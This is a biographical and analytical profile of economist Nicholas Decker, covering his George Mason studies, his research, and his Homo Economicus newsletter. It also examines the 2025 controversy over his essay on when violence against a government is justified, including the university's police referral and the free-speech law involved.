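# Nicholas Decker: economics study at George Mason University and the Homo Economicus newsletter

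## Study and research at George Mason University

Nicholas Decker began a doctorate in economics at George Mason University in Virginia in 2023. In June 2024, after the first year of doctoral study, Decker started *Homo Economicus*, a Substack newsletter about economic research. It is named after the self-interested, rational person whom many economic models assume. In most of the newsletter, Decker explains academic papers or argues with them. In July 2025, for instance, Decker wrote about who bears the cost of tariffs and why inflation rises in many countries at once.

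Graduate students in economics mostly write for supervisors and journals, but Decker has a general readership. The first recognition came from the economist Tyler Cowen, whose programme gave Decker a grant within months of the newsletter's launch. An essay published in April 2025 drew much wider notice, including press coverage and a response from the university.

Most of the public information about Decker's studies comes from Decker, chiefly from two versions of a CV, one in a copy from April 2025 and the other in a copy from November 2025. A self-written CV is good evidence of how its author wanted to present their career, but weaker evidence that each entry is true, since nobody has to check it before it goes online. Other people could easily contradict a false claim about a degree or a named employer, though. A CV also can't show how good the work was. Decker had written the later version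 by November, but may have done so months earlier.

### Degrees and doctoral status

Decker lists a BS in economics from George Mason in May 2023 and graduate study there from August 2023.

In the April 2025 copy of his CV, Decker expected to receive his PhD in May 2027, less than four years after starting. Five or six years is common for an American economics doctorate. The November copy gives no expected date and lists the doctorate as "Begun 2023, on pause".

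The same CV also lists "Graduate Student" from August 2023 to the present. Both entries could be right, because students on leave often remain registered at their university, or Decker may have updated only one of them. Neither entry gives a reason or a date for the pause. If the April copy was up to date, Decker added the pause to the CV between April and November 2025.

Decker's status is a little less clear in January 2026, when they were still introducing themself online as an economics PhD student at George Mason and looking for work as a research assistant or a pre-doc in the coming year. Alongside this description was a list of favourite essays that included "The Gains From Trade Are Not The Gains From Trade", which Decker published on 14 July 2025. They had therefore edited the text since that essay came out, and either wrote "PhD student" then or left it in place.

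A pre-doc is a full-time research job, usually one or two years long, taken before entering or re-entering a doctoral programme. PREDOC, a consortium that promotes such jobs, runs workshops for applicants. A speaker in its *PRE Workshop 2026 Recordings* (2026) said that most faculty want coding skills, or some econometrics (statistical methods applied to economic data) or statistics, that roughly match their projects. Earlier research experience and a real interest in doing a PhD help but are not required.

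On paper, Decker fits that description well. They list econometrics, R and Python among their skills, and they had already worked for two professors. But looking for a pre-doc after starting a doctorate is unusual, because someone in the middle of a programme would normally have little use for one. The search therefore seems to fit "on pause" better than "PhD student". It doesn't show whether Decker meant to return to George Mason, apply somewhere else or do neither.

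Decker was still writing the newsletter on 8 July 2026, answering readers' questions in *Answering YOUR Questions* (Decker, 2026), beginning with why economists are bad at explaining their work to the public. The post doesn't show whether Decker was still pursuing the degree. It is safest to say that Decker began a doctorate at George Mason in 2023 and later listed it as on pause, because the evidence doesn't establish that Decker is a current PhD student or has dropped out.

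### Research assistance

Decker worked as a research assistant to two economists from January to August 2023, until the doctorate began. They call the post "undergraduate", although Decker graduated in May.

One of the two was Stephan Heblich of the University of Toronto, whose first name Decker spells "Stephen". Decker did research for him in the National Archives on how firearms dispersed after the American Civil War. Decker doesn't explain what the project was for. Economists usually collect records of this kind to compare places, for example to see whether counties that ended up with many more guns than others later developed differently.

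The other was Mark Koyama, an economic historian at George Mason. For him, Decker coded the biographies of historical figures from the reign of Queen Mary, presumably Mary I, who ruled England from 1553 to 1558 and restored Catholicism. To code a biography, a research assistant reads it and turns it into a row of data, with a column for each thing the researcher wants to count, such as the person's office or religion. A historian can then analyse a few hundred lives statistically.

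Both are typical jobs for an assistant, and they would have given Decker practice in the slow work of creating data for economic history. Decker names no publication from either, but that probably means little, since archival projects often take years to publish.

### Working papers

Decker's November CV lists only one working paper, "Primogeniture and Emigration from Germany". Authors circulate working papers before, or without, publishing them in a journal, so referees may not have checked them.

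Primogeniture is the custom by which the eldest son inherits all of the family's land. In nineteenth-century Germany, inheritance rules varied by region. Some areas passed a farm undivided to a single heir, while in others, especially in the southwest, families split the land among the children. According to a familiar account of industrialisation, more people stayed in the countryside where land was divided, because a sole heir's brothers had nothing to stay for and left to work in the new industrial towns or emigrated.

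If that is right, inheritance rules should have affected who left Germany. Decker tested this using the 1880 US census, in which people reported their birthplaces. Each German birthplace can be matched to its region's inheritance rule, so emigrants from the two kinds of region can be compared. Decker found no evidence that primogeniture forced second sons out of the countryside.

How much weight can this null result bear? There are at least two reasons for caution, and both come from the data.

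- An American census only counts people who went to America. A second son who left the farm for Berlin or the Ruhr had also left the countryside, and he is invisible in it. So the test covers emigration overseas and says little about the move to German towns, which is the part that matters most for industrialisation.
- German immigrants in 1880 often gave their birthplace as a state, such as Bavaria or Prussia. Prussia covered more than half of the German Empire and had both inheritance customs within its borders. Unless the answers are more precise than that, some emigrants end up under the wrong rule. Mistakes of this sort tend to shrink any real difference between the groups, so an effect could exist and still not show up.

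On the CV, Decker describes the finding modestly, as an absence of evidence. Elsewhere they go further, arguing that it "sharply challenges" accounts of the industrial revolution that give family structure a large role. The modest wording seems about right to me, as the stronger claim looks like a lot to conclude from one census.

*Have the Poor Always Been Less Likely to Migrate?* (Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson, 2012) studied a related question with data on 50,000 Norwegian men. It covered moves both within Norway and abroad between 1850 and 1913, and so included people whom an American census misses. It found that family wealth made men less likely to migrate. This doesn't contradict Decker, because the paper is about a different country and about wealth rather than primogeniture as such. But it suggests that a fuller test for Germany would need records from Germany itself.

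Decker is unlikely to run such a test soon. They labelled the draft, their only listed paper, version 0.5 and put it on hiatus, saying it has "nowhere to go". The result is therefore best treated as preliminary.

Decker had earlier worked on a paper about cotton textiles. It is absent from the November CV, as are other projects that Decker had listed in April. Decker doesn't give a reason for the omissions in the CV.

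### Grant and scholarship

Decker lists two awards, and outside confirmation exists for the first.

In 2024, Decker received a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason. Cowen directs the centre and has led the programme since 2018, according to George Mason University (2025). The programme's winners are named on Marginal Revolution, a blog Cowen writes for daily. *Emergent Ventures, 37th cohort* (2024), published there in September, lists Decker as an economics PhD student at George Mason. It gives the grant's purpose as writing the Substack and general career support, but does not include amounts.

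Decker's grant is best understood as a risk taken on a promising person rather than a judgment of his research, and the newsletter was only about three months old at the time. Daniel Houser, who chairs George Mason's economics department, described Cowen's approach as one of "rapid decisions and taking an occasional risk", with money for both established scholars and people at the very start of their careers. Decker's cohort had 22 entries, including a 17-year-old working on poverty alleviation, an MIT researcher using AI for economic research and someone turning duckweed into bioplastics. Cowen also teaches in the department where Decker was studying, so the grant showed confidence in Decker from within his own department.

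The second award is a "CSPC scholarship" from 2025. Decker doesn't spell out the abbreviation, but judging by the initials and the setting, it probably refers to the *Center for the Study of Public Choice (CSPC)*, a centre in the same economics department that is listed in EDIRC, a directory of economics institutions. Public choice is the branch of economics that studies politics with the tools economists use for markets. Both Koyama and Cowen are on the centre's faculty, and it would be a natural source of funding for a George Mason doctoral student. The centre's list of *Annual Reports* ends with 2023–24, too early to include a 2025 scholarship, so for now Decker is the only source for the award.

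## The Homo Economicus newsletter and other public writing

Emergent Ventures gave Decker money to write a newsletter, and most of Decker's published work has appeared there. Decker's later CV lists one working paper and nearly 300 articles.

### Start and growth

According to that CV, Decker started blogging in June 2024. This fits the opening lines of "My Best Work This Year", a post from the summer of 2025, where Decker mentions having blogged "in earnest" for over a year. Those lines appear in Paper Trails' *All articles from Nicholas Decker*.

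June 2024 is the best-supported start date for the newsletter, though "in earnest" allows for some earlier posts. Decker's profile on the newsletter still read "GMU, Econ, undergrad" more than two years after they graduated, so they presumably wrote it before May 2023. That is one hint of an earlier start, but many people open a Substack account just to read other newsletters, so Decker may have written the profile before starting their own.

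The April 2025 copy of Decker's CV lists more than 150 articles and 1,300 subscribers. The November copy lists nearly 300 articles, almost 5,000 subscribers and over a million views. Some of the new subscribers may have come from the publicity around the April 2025 essay, but these totals aren't enough to confirm it.

These figures all come from Decker. Outsiders can't easily check the subscriber count, which probably includes free subscribers. The count of "nearly 300" articles is plausible. Decker published 12 posts in the 23 days from 25 June to 17 July 2025, and at that pace they would have written about 270 between June 2024 and November 2025. There is no comparable figure for 2026.

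### Why Decker writes it

There seems to be no record of why Decker started the newsletter. Decker's explanations all came later, so they are better evidence of why Decker kept writing it.

The fullest one is in the July 2026 answers to readers, where Decker partly blamed the public for economists' poor communication. Decker thinks the public prefers a surprising fact to a true one, and compared such facts to a rabbit coming out of a hat, saying that everyone enjoys the trick but few people want to know how to make the hat.

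Decker is more interested in a paper's methods than in its results. Results depend on conditions that change, they argued, whereas a good method can answer many questions. For example, an estimate of how much drivers cut back when petrol prices rise may be useless once half of them own electric cars, but economists can use the same method to produce a new one. Decker therefore tries to explain first whether a paper could support its claim even in theory, then whether the data do support it, and finally how it fits with what else economists know.

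Although this is a good reason to distrust bare findings, someone deciding whether to support a tariff still needs a result, and Decker often supplies one. In "Imprison Younger Offenders Longer", one of the favourite essays listed on their website, Decker argues that age at first offence reveals something about a person's underlying criminality and that judges should take it into account. The summary of another favourite, "Should Effective Altruists Have Kids?", is simply "yes".

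Decker also enjoys economics, and *Berry-Hausman-Pakes Should Win the Nobel Prize* compares being a fan of it to being a fan of baseball. In the July 2026 answers, Decker doubted that they had any great talent for explaining the subject, and gave more credit to enthusiasm and having lots of time to read. They thought many economists could do more, but said some are content just to publish and much of the profession frowns on popular writing.

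### A close reading

Decker's *The Economist As Reporter* is a good example of how they analyse a paper in detail, although it is also a manifesto. The paper it examines is by the economist Joshua Blonz, who studied a California programme that paid for energy-saving improvements in low-income homes. The programme mostly replaced old refrigerators. A household could get a new one free if its old one dated from before 1993, when federal efficiency standards changed. The projected saving in electricity was $326.

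The programme paid contractors for each job, and it relied on them to report how old the refrigerator was. A contractor who recorded a 1993 model as a 1992 model, and then replaced it, earned $222 more. Blonz had several pieces of evidence that contractors were doing this:

- The records contained a suspicious heap of refrigerators from just before 1993. The heap came from refrigerators with no model number on record, and contractors had misreported about half of those.
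- In 2012, California moved the cut-off to 1998. The number of "1992" refrigerators halved within the month, and a new heap appeared at 1997.
- San Diego ran the programme separately, with stricter checks, and had no such heap.

The change in the cut-off is the most convincing of these. If shops had just sold an unusual number of refrigerators in 1992, the heap would have stayed where it was when the rule changed. San Diego is weaker evidence by itself because it might have differed from the rest of California in other ways, but it suggests that better checks could have stopped the fraud. Elsewhere, auditors came only after the contractor had taken the old refrigerator away, so they could confirm that the contractor had done the job but not that the household had qualified.

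With electricity valued at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the fraud turned a net benefit of $61 per household into a loss of $106. Decker adds that society would have been better off if the contractors had billed for replacements they never made, because that would have wasted no real resources. The size of the loss is less certain than the fraud itself, since a higher value for electricity would make every replacement look better.

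Decker wants more economists to do this kind of work, and expects AI to push them towards it. A young economist, Decker writes, may now spend seven years on the paper that is meant to get them a job. AI will make the coding and statistics easy, but it can't do fieldwork or uncover corruption, so Decker thinks economists should become more like investigative reporters. They want the profession to reward new datasets, and to value many good studies of particular industries as highly as one great paper. Decker points out that economics has changed before: one of George Stigler's studies of information used prices from 27 car dealers, which would be a tiny sample today.

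Decker's comparison with journalists is a bit unfair. He claims that a reporter on the refrigerator story could only have interviewed people, without learning how big the problem was. But a data journalist with the same records could have counted the refrigerators by year and seen the heap, though estimating the cost to society really does need an economist.

It is also unclear how much AI would have helped Blonz. He studied the years 2009 to 2012 and released the working paper in 2019, which Decker rightly considers too late to be much use. Faster coding would have shortened the delay only if coding caused it, and Decker doesn't discuss the cause.

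### Surveys of economists' careers

Some of Decker's longest posts cover the whole body of work of a single economist, such as Raj Chetty or Paul Krugman. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on technology, includes Decker's "The Work of Chad Jones" (2025) in a reading list called the *'tech economics' directory*. Jones is a Stanford economist who studies how new ideas drive economic growth.

In his post on Steven Berry, Jerry Hausman and Ariel Pakes, Decker also said that he both wanted and expected them to win the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. He expected the prize to recognise Berry and Pakes for transforming industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete, and Hausman for making the tools they used. The prize went instead to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt.

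*The Life's Work of Banerjee, Duflo, and Kremer* surveys the research of Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, who won the Nobel in 2019 for testing policies against poverty with randomised trials. In these trials, researchers treat a randomly chosen group and compare it with an untreated group. Decker spends much of the survey on their other research, including Banerjee's model of herd behaviour.

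In Decker's version of the model, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better, and each person also gets a private hint, which may be wrong. Suppose 99 of the hints favour B, but the first person's favours A:

1. The first person goes to A.
2. The second person's own hint favours B, but they can infer from the first person's choice that the other hint favoured A. If the two hints are equally reliable they cancel out, which leaves the 51%, so the second person goes to A as well.
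3. The third person learns nothing from the second, who would have chosen A with either hint. They are in the same position as the second person, and so is everyone after them.

All 100 people end up in A, although almost all of the evidence favours B. They would have done at least as well if nobody had seen what the others chose.

Decker also explains Duflo's most-cited paper, which she wrote with Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. It is about difference-in-differences, a method for estimating a law's effect by comparing how an outcome such as wages changed in places that passed it and places that didn't. Wages in one year are usually close to wages the year before, so ten years of data contain much less information than ten independent observations. Researchers who ignore this become far too confident in their results. The three economists demonstrated the problem by assigning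 imaginary laws to states and years at random. A sound test should have detected an effect about 5% of the time, but the usual one did so up to 45% of the time. They also counted 92 papers that used the method in six journals over ten years.

Decker explains the main point well but gets one detail slightly wrong. They describe the problem as one person's wages being similar from year to year. The original study used average wages by state, so the problem is that a state's average wages are similar from year to year.

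Decker writes these surveys as an admirer, and calls Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer "my heroes" on the website. The surveys still include some criticism. Decker notes that Duflo's later research lowered her early estimate that an extra year of school raised wages in Indonesia by 6.8% to 10.6%. But someone looking for the case against randomised trials should probably start elsewhere.

### Trade, industrial policy and prices

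Decker favours open trade mainly because it helps ideas spread. In "The Gains From Trade Are Not The Gains From Trade", he argues that the spread of ideas matters much more for economic growth than the textbook gains, which countries get by making what they are relatively good at and buying the rest. He argues that these one-off gains come nowhere close to explaining growth.

Decker is also fairly sympathetic to industrial policy, in which a government supports particular industries. They think much of the evidence people cite for it is poor, but that good evidence exists. But they object to using tariffs for this, which they call the worst possible way to subsidise domestic industry.

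The standard argument for subsidizing an industry instead of protecting it with tariffs is that tariffs also raise costs for the industry's customers. A tariff on imported steel helps domestic steelmakers by letting them charge more, but carmakers and builders then pay more for steel. A direct subsidy helps the steelmakers without raising that price. The "never" in the title of Decker's essay, "Why Tariffs Are Never the Optimal Industrial Policy", may still be too strong, because subsidies cost the government money while tariffs raise it. That could matter a lot to a poor country that struggles to collect other taxes.

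Decker likes puzzles about prices, and has asked why firms often charge the same price across a market when local demand varies, and why identical products sell at different prices. In July 2025, Decker wrote about shops that promise to match any rival's lower price. These promises can weaken competition, even though they look fiercely competitive. A rival that cuts its price no longer wins customers from the shop, so it has less reason to cut.

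Readers seem to prefer the broader posts. "What Do Economists Do?", an overview of the field's methods, had 35 likes, the most of the 12 posts from that summer. A post on whether economists can measure markups, the gap between what a product costs to make and its price, had eight.

### Writing on AI

Decker published "How AI Can Make Us Poorer", about learning by doing in the labour market, on 10 September 2025. In "Why Does Unemployment Happen", Decker compares two explanations of why some people are out of work even in normal times. The first is search frictions, meaning that workers and employers need time to find each other. The second is efficiency wages, where employers pay more than they have to so that workers will fear losing their jobs, and at those wages there aren't enough jobs for everyone. If AI makes it easier to find a new job, unemployment should fall under the first explanation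 but rise under the second, because losing a job becomes less frightening and employers have to pay even more to keep people working hard.

Decker concludes that search frictions are the likelier explanation, but adds that large language models may still increase unemployment if people can send applications faster than employers can sort them. One reader replied that this may not matter much, since AI could make human labour worth too little to live on, however quickly people find jobs. That is a reasonable objection to treating the essay as a general forecast about AI and work, though it doesn't undermine Decker's narrower point about job searches.

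### X, Bluesky and Wikipedia

Decker has probably reached more people on X than through the newsletter. The later CV reports more than 200 threads on economics papers, seen by "tens of millions of people". The true number is probably smaller, because X counts views, so someone who scrolls past five threads is counted five times. Even 20 million views would average about 100,000 per thread, compared with roughly 3,500 for a newsletter article.

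In *The Economist As Reporter*, Decker told other economists that they would have to be on Twitter and Substack, and that those who hate talking to the public should hire someone to do it, adding "DMs open". Decker also has an account on Bluesky, a network similar to X, but doesn't list it on the CV.

Decker mentions having written "numerous" Wikipedia articles on economists and names 11 of the subjects. Several, such as Chad Jones, Pete Klenow and Chang-Tai Hsieh, are known for work on economic growth, and others, such as Marc Melitz and Arnaud Costinot, for work on trade. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the current articles may contain little of Decker's text. However, each article's public history lists every edit by username, so someone who knew Decker's username could check exactly what they wrote.

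## Press coverage of the April 2025 essay

On 16 April 2025, Decker published the essay "When Must We Kill Them?" in *Homo Economicus*. Decker accused Donald Trump's administration of authoritarian conduct and argued that citizens need a threshold for when resistance to such a government may become violent. Decker's possible triggers included cancelled elections and defiance of the courts.

The essay brought Decker far more press attention than the economics had. Most of the coverage came from local news, online magazines and outlets that follow campus politics. Many people probably knew the essay only from Decker's post promoting it on X. The post had over 10 million views within days, according to *How to Get a Visit from the Secret Service*, political commentator Richard Hanania's introduction to an interview with Decker.

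### The referral and the added note

The next day, George Mason University announced in *University condemns call for violence* (2025) that campus police had referred "a recent essay" by a student to state and federal law enforcement "for evaluation of criminal behavior". The university condemned "this and all encouragements of violence" but did not name Decker or the essay.

The College Fix, a conservative campus news site, dates the university's X post to Thursday evening, 17 April, in *George Mason PhD student asks ‘when must we kill’ Trump, his administration*. The listing for Ground News' *George Mason University condemns student essay advocating violence* (2025) credits the Washington television station WUSA9 with a report that same Thursday. Some copies of the post are dated 18 April, probably because of a time-zone difference.

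Decker added a note to the essay on Friday morning, after the referral. In it, Decker wrote that violence could be used only after every other remedy had failed, and only to defend the Constitution and democracy. Decker ruled it out as a response to decisions that were "merely unwise or disastrous", and wrote that any violence must be limited to people who held power and were unjustly refusing to give it up.

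Jared Gould, who covered the story for Minding the Campus, a website critical of left-wing politics in universities, saw this as a retreat. Decker replied on X, "I haven't walked back anything", and said the notes were for people who had read the essay badly. Gould reported the reply in *Advocating Violence Is Permissible—If You’re a Campus Leftist* (2025).

Decker has a point, since the essay already set conditions. FFXnow (2025), a local news site in Fairfax County, Virginia, reported that he had also written that it might be best to wait for elections. But the note made the limits much clearer, so anyone who first read the essay after Friday morning saw a more cautious version than the one the university had referred.

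### The Secret Service visit and the outcome

Decker announced the Secret Service's visit in an X post dated 18 April. In it, Decker described "a lovely chat" with "an amicable resolution of differences", and wrote that their conduct was "fully legal". In the Daily Dot article *When must we kill them?*, Katherine Huggins reported that the post had more than three million views. When someone on X asked for proof, Decker shared a security camera image showing them with the agents.

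The image is decent evidence that the visit happened, but it doesn't show what the agents concluded. Decker's is the only first-hand account of that. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free-speech organisation, also wrote that the agents agreed Decker had broken no laws, but it gave no source and may have been repeating Decker's post.

Salon's *A college student wrote a blog about killing tyrants* reported that the Secret Service did not arrest Decker and that he had learned the university would not pursue disciplinary action. Decker told Salon this on a Friday. The date was most likely 25 April, because the article mentions FBI raids on students in Michigan that took place on the Wednesday of that week.

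Decker is the only source for the university's decision not to impose discipline. In the statement Salon quoted, the university explained the referral but didn't mention discipline. There is no particular reason to doubt Decker, though, since the university could easily have corrected a false claim. Decker's later CV lists the doctorate as on pause, but nothing in the record links the pause to the essay.

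Decker also received threats. Hanania wrote that they were arriving constantly by email and on X. Decker told Salon that the harassment had so far stayed online.

### Did the essay call for violence?

People who had read the same essay described it very differently:

- The university told Salon that Decker had called for "the killings of federal officials", and referred to "threats" against federal authorities.
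- FFXnow wrote that the essay did not explicitly call for violence against any administration officials.
- In an earlier article for Minding the Campus, Gould wrote that Decker "explicitly called for violence", though he also noted that Decker had urged protest and non-cooperation with federal authorities.

Much of the disagreement is over whether Decker was writing about the future or the present. He mostly argues that violent resistance would become justified if the government did certain things. On that conditional reading, FFXnow was right.

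But the triggers included jailing political opponents and defying court orders. The College Fix reported that Decker alleged elsewhere in the essay that Trump had already arbitrarily imprisoned opponents and, in many cases, ignored court orders. A reader who accepted both the allegations and the threshold could reasonably conclude that the country had crossed it.

Decker's X posts make the milder reading harder to defend. In one, he wrote that there would be no choice but war if the administration continued on its course, which is a much lower threshold than cancelled elections. Gould cited this post as evidence but put a loose paraphrase of it in quotation marks.

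It is probably fairest to say that Decker endorsed political violence under certain conditions and left it unclear whether some of them had already been met. The university's summary to Salon omits the conditions, while FFXnow's summary makes the essay sound more hypothetical than it was.

### Incitement and true threats

George Mason is a public university, so the First Amendment limits what it can do about a student's speech. American law generally protects abstract endorsements of violence. The two exceptions at issue are incitement and true threats.

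Incitement is speech that is intended to cause imminent lawless action and likely to cause it. The Supreme Court set this test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969. Someone who urges an angry crowd to storm the building in front of it could meet the test. The test is much harder to apply to an essay about what citizens should do if a government cancels elections, because there is no immediate act for readers to commit.

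A true threat is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group, whether or not the speaker means to carry it out. In *Watts v. United States*, also from 1969, the Court overturned the conviction of a young man who had told a rally that, if the army made him carry a rifle, President Lyndon Johnson was the first man he wanted in his sights. The Court treated the remark as political exaggeration, partly because he had made it conditional on being drafted, which he said would never happen.

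Lyrissa Lidsky, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Florida, told Salon that Decker's essay was neither incitement nor a true threat. She called it "a musing about when violence would be justified" and thought the Secret Service was right not to arrest him. She added that earlier attempts on Trump's life gave the agency reason to take apparent threats more seriously.

FIRE reached the same conclusion about the essay. Zach Greenberg, a FIRE lawyer, said the First Amendment protects "rhetorical hyperbole and the mere endorsement of violence". He described the essay as "calling for violence against the Trump administration", so his defence holds even if the university read the essay correctly.

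FIRE's *George Mason University calls cops on student for article criticizing Trump* is a little less careful. It defends the essay by citing the last-resort wording in Decker's note, without mentioning that he added the note after the referral. It also says that a true threat requires "imminent" intent, but imminence is part of the test for incitement. Neither slip changes the conclusion, because the essay already had conditions before the note and Decker expressed no plan to attack anyone.

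Gould reported that Adam Kissel, a colleague at Minding the Campus, thought FIRE's account mischaracterised the essay, which in his view went beyond philosophical musing. Kissel may well be right, but that doesn't settle the legal question, because an author can sincerely recommend violence in some future situation without inciting or threatening it.

Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, harshly criticized the essay but opposed prosecuting Decker, as he has long opposed treating violent speech as a crime. In a column also titled *When Must We Kill Them?*, Turley (2025) called the essay "deeply depressing" and objected that Trump had won office democratically and that the courts were already working through the disputes.

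### Was the university right to refer Decker?

Wayne Unger, a law professor at Quinnipiac University, told Salon that George Mason had done nothing unconstitutional by reporting speech it thought might be criminal, but that it had no legal basis for disciplining Decker. George Mason said that threats against federal officials were outside its police's jurisdiction and that they had followed standard procedure.

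FIRE's objection is more about what a university should do than what it is allowed to do. It argued that calling the police over political commentary teaches students that federal agents might turn up if they write something controversial. This does harm even when nobody makes an arrest, because some students stay quiet and no record shows it.

A university police force has little expertise in judging threats to a president and would look very bad if it had ignored a real one, so the referral itself seems defensible. The public condemnation is harder to justify on those grounds, because the police could have made the referral privately. By announcing that it had sent a student's essay for "evaluation of criminal behavior", the university suggested that Decker might be a criminal before anyone had evaluated the essay.

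Unger went further and said that, given the administration's other actions, people should see moves like the one against Decker as an effort "to chill speech or to retaliate". Decker's case is weak evidence of this, because the university made the referral and the Secret Service would probably look into an apparent threat to any president. Unger thought the immigration cases against international students best illustrated the administration's attacks on free speech.

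Gould, by contrast, praised the referral but thought the university could have done more. He was confident that it would have expelled a student who wrote the same essay about Joe Biden. As evidence, he said it had punished conservative students for handing out flyers. If that was unfair, it would be a good reason to treat those students better, but not a legal basis for expelling Decker.

### How the press described Decker

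Salon called Decker a "self-described liberal" whose blog was mostly about libertarian economic policy and featured interviews with "far-right commentators like Richard Hanania". The claim about interviews looks wrong. Hanania interviewed Decker for Hanania's own newsletter, so Salon may have reversed their roles.

The newsletter's archive doesn't support the description either. Of the 12 posts that Decker published in early summer 2025, 11 are about economics or the use of money, and the other reviews two films. The ten posts on his front page from September 2025 are more political, with titles about abortion, the justice system and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Neither list includes an interview, but both are from after Salon's article, so an earlier interview is possible.

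The label "libertarian" is partly right for Decker. They support open trade and complained to Salon about tariffs, price controls and other limits on free enterprise. But they also have some sympathy for industrial policy, and in most of the newsletter they explain research rather than campaign for policies.

The label "campus leftist" in Gould's headline fits Decker less well. Decker criticized the Trump administration to Salon as "spiritually leftist". Huggins found left-wingers who praised Decker's courage but said they usually disagreed with Decker. One called Decker a "neolib", short for neoliberal, a term people on the left rarely use as praise.

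Hanania's portrait is friendlier and better informed. He called Decker "a kind of über nerd" who lit up when discussing dense economics papers, and said one of his favourite Decker articles was about how consulting can make firms more efficient. He disagreed with Decker about discussing political violence at that point, but accepted that a government could cross a line that would justify violence. He also suspected that Decker, like him, had a weakness for trolling Trump's supporters.

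Hanania met Decker in June 2024 at Manifest, a forecasting conference, where he encouraged Decker to write more and, as he remembered it, not to be afraid of being provocative. Decker started blogging in earnest that month. The encouragement may have helped get the newsletter going, though Decker doesn't seem to have credited it.

Decker mostly wanted to talk to Salon about trade. When the reporter asked what advice they had for other students facing the administration's crackdown, Decker said free expression was very important, then turned to how trade carries ideas across borders. Some of these ideas are tacit, meaning people learn them by working together rather than by reading. Decker said this was one reason export subsidies are not equivalent to tariffs, "in spite of the Lerner symmetry".

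The remark, as Salon quoted it, is slightly confusing. The economist Abba Lerner showed in 1936 that, under certain assumptions, a uniform tax on imports has the same effect as an equal tax on exports. An export subsidy works in the opposite direction from an export tax, so Lerner's result does not make subsidies and tariffs equivalent. Decker may have skipped a step, or Salon may have left one out of the quotation. But his point about ideas was serious, and he made it the subject of an essay that July.

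### Effect on Decker's career

When Salon asked about finding a job, Decker said "I think this does benefit me", because the attention had drawn people to their work. They made the same prediction to Hanania, who was surprised. Turley, by contrast, wrote that Decker had damaged their chances of teaching.

So far there is more evidence that Decker gained new readers than new jobs. In a summer 2025 post collected at Paper Trails, Decker wrote that many subscribers had joined "quite recently". The essay probably brought some of them, although Decker was also publishing several posts a week.

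A hiring committee may react quite differently from newsletter readers, since professors who liked the economics might still worry about the publicity. Rejected applicants seldom find out why. Decker was still looking for research work in January 2026, but that is weak evidence of the essay's effect, because pre-docs are competitive and Decker was an unusual candidate anyway.
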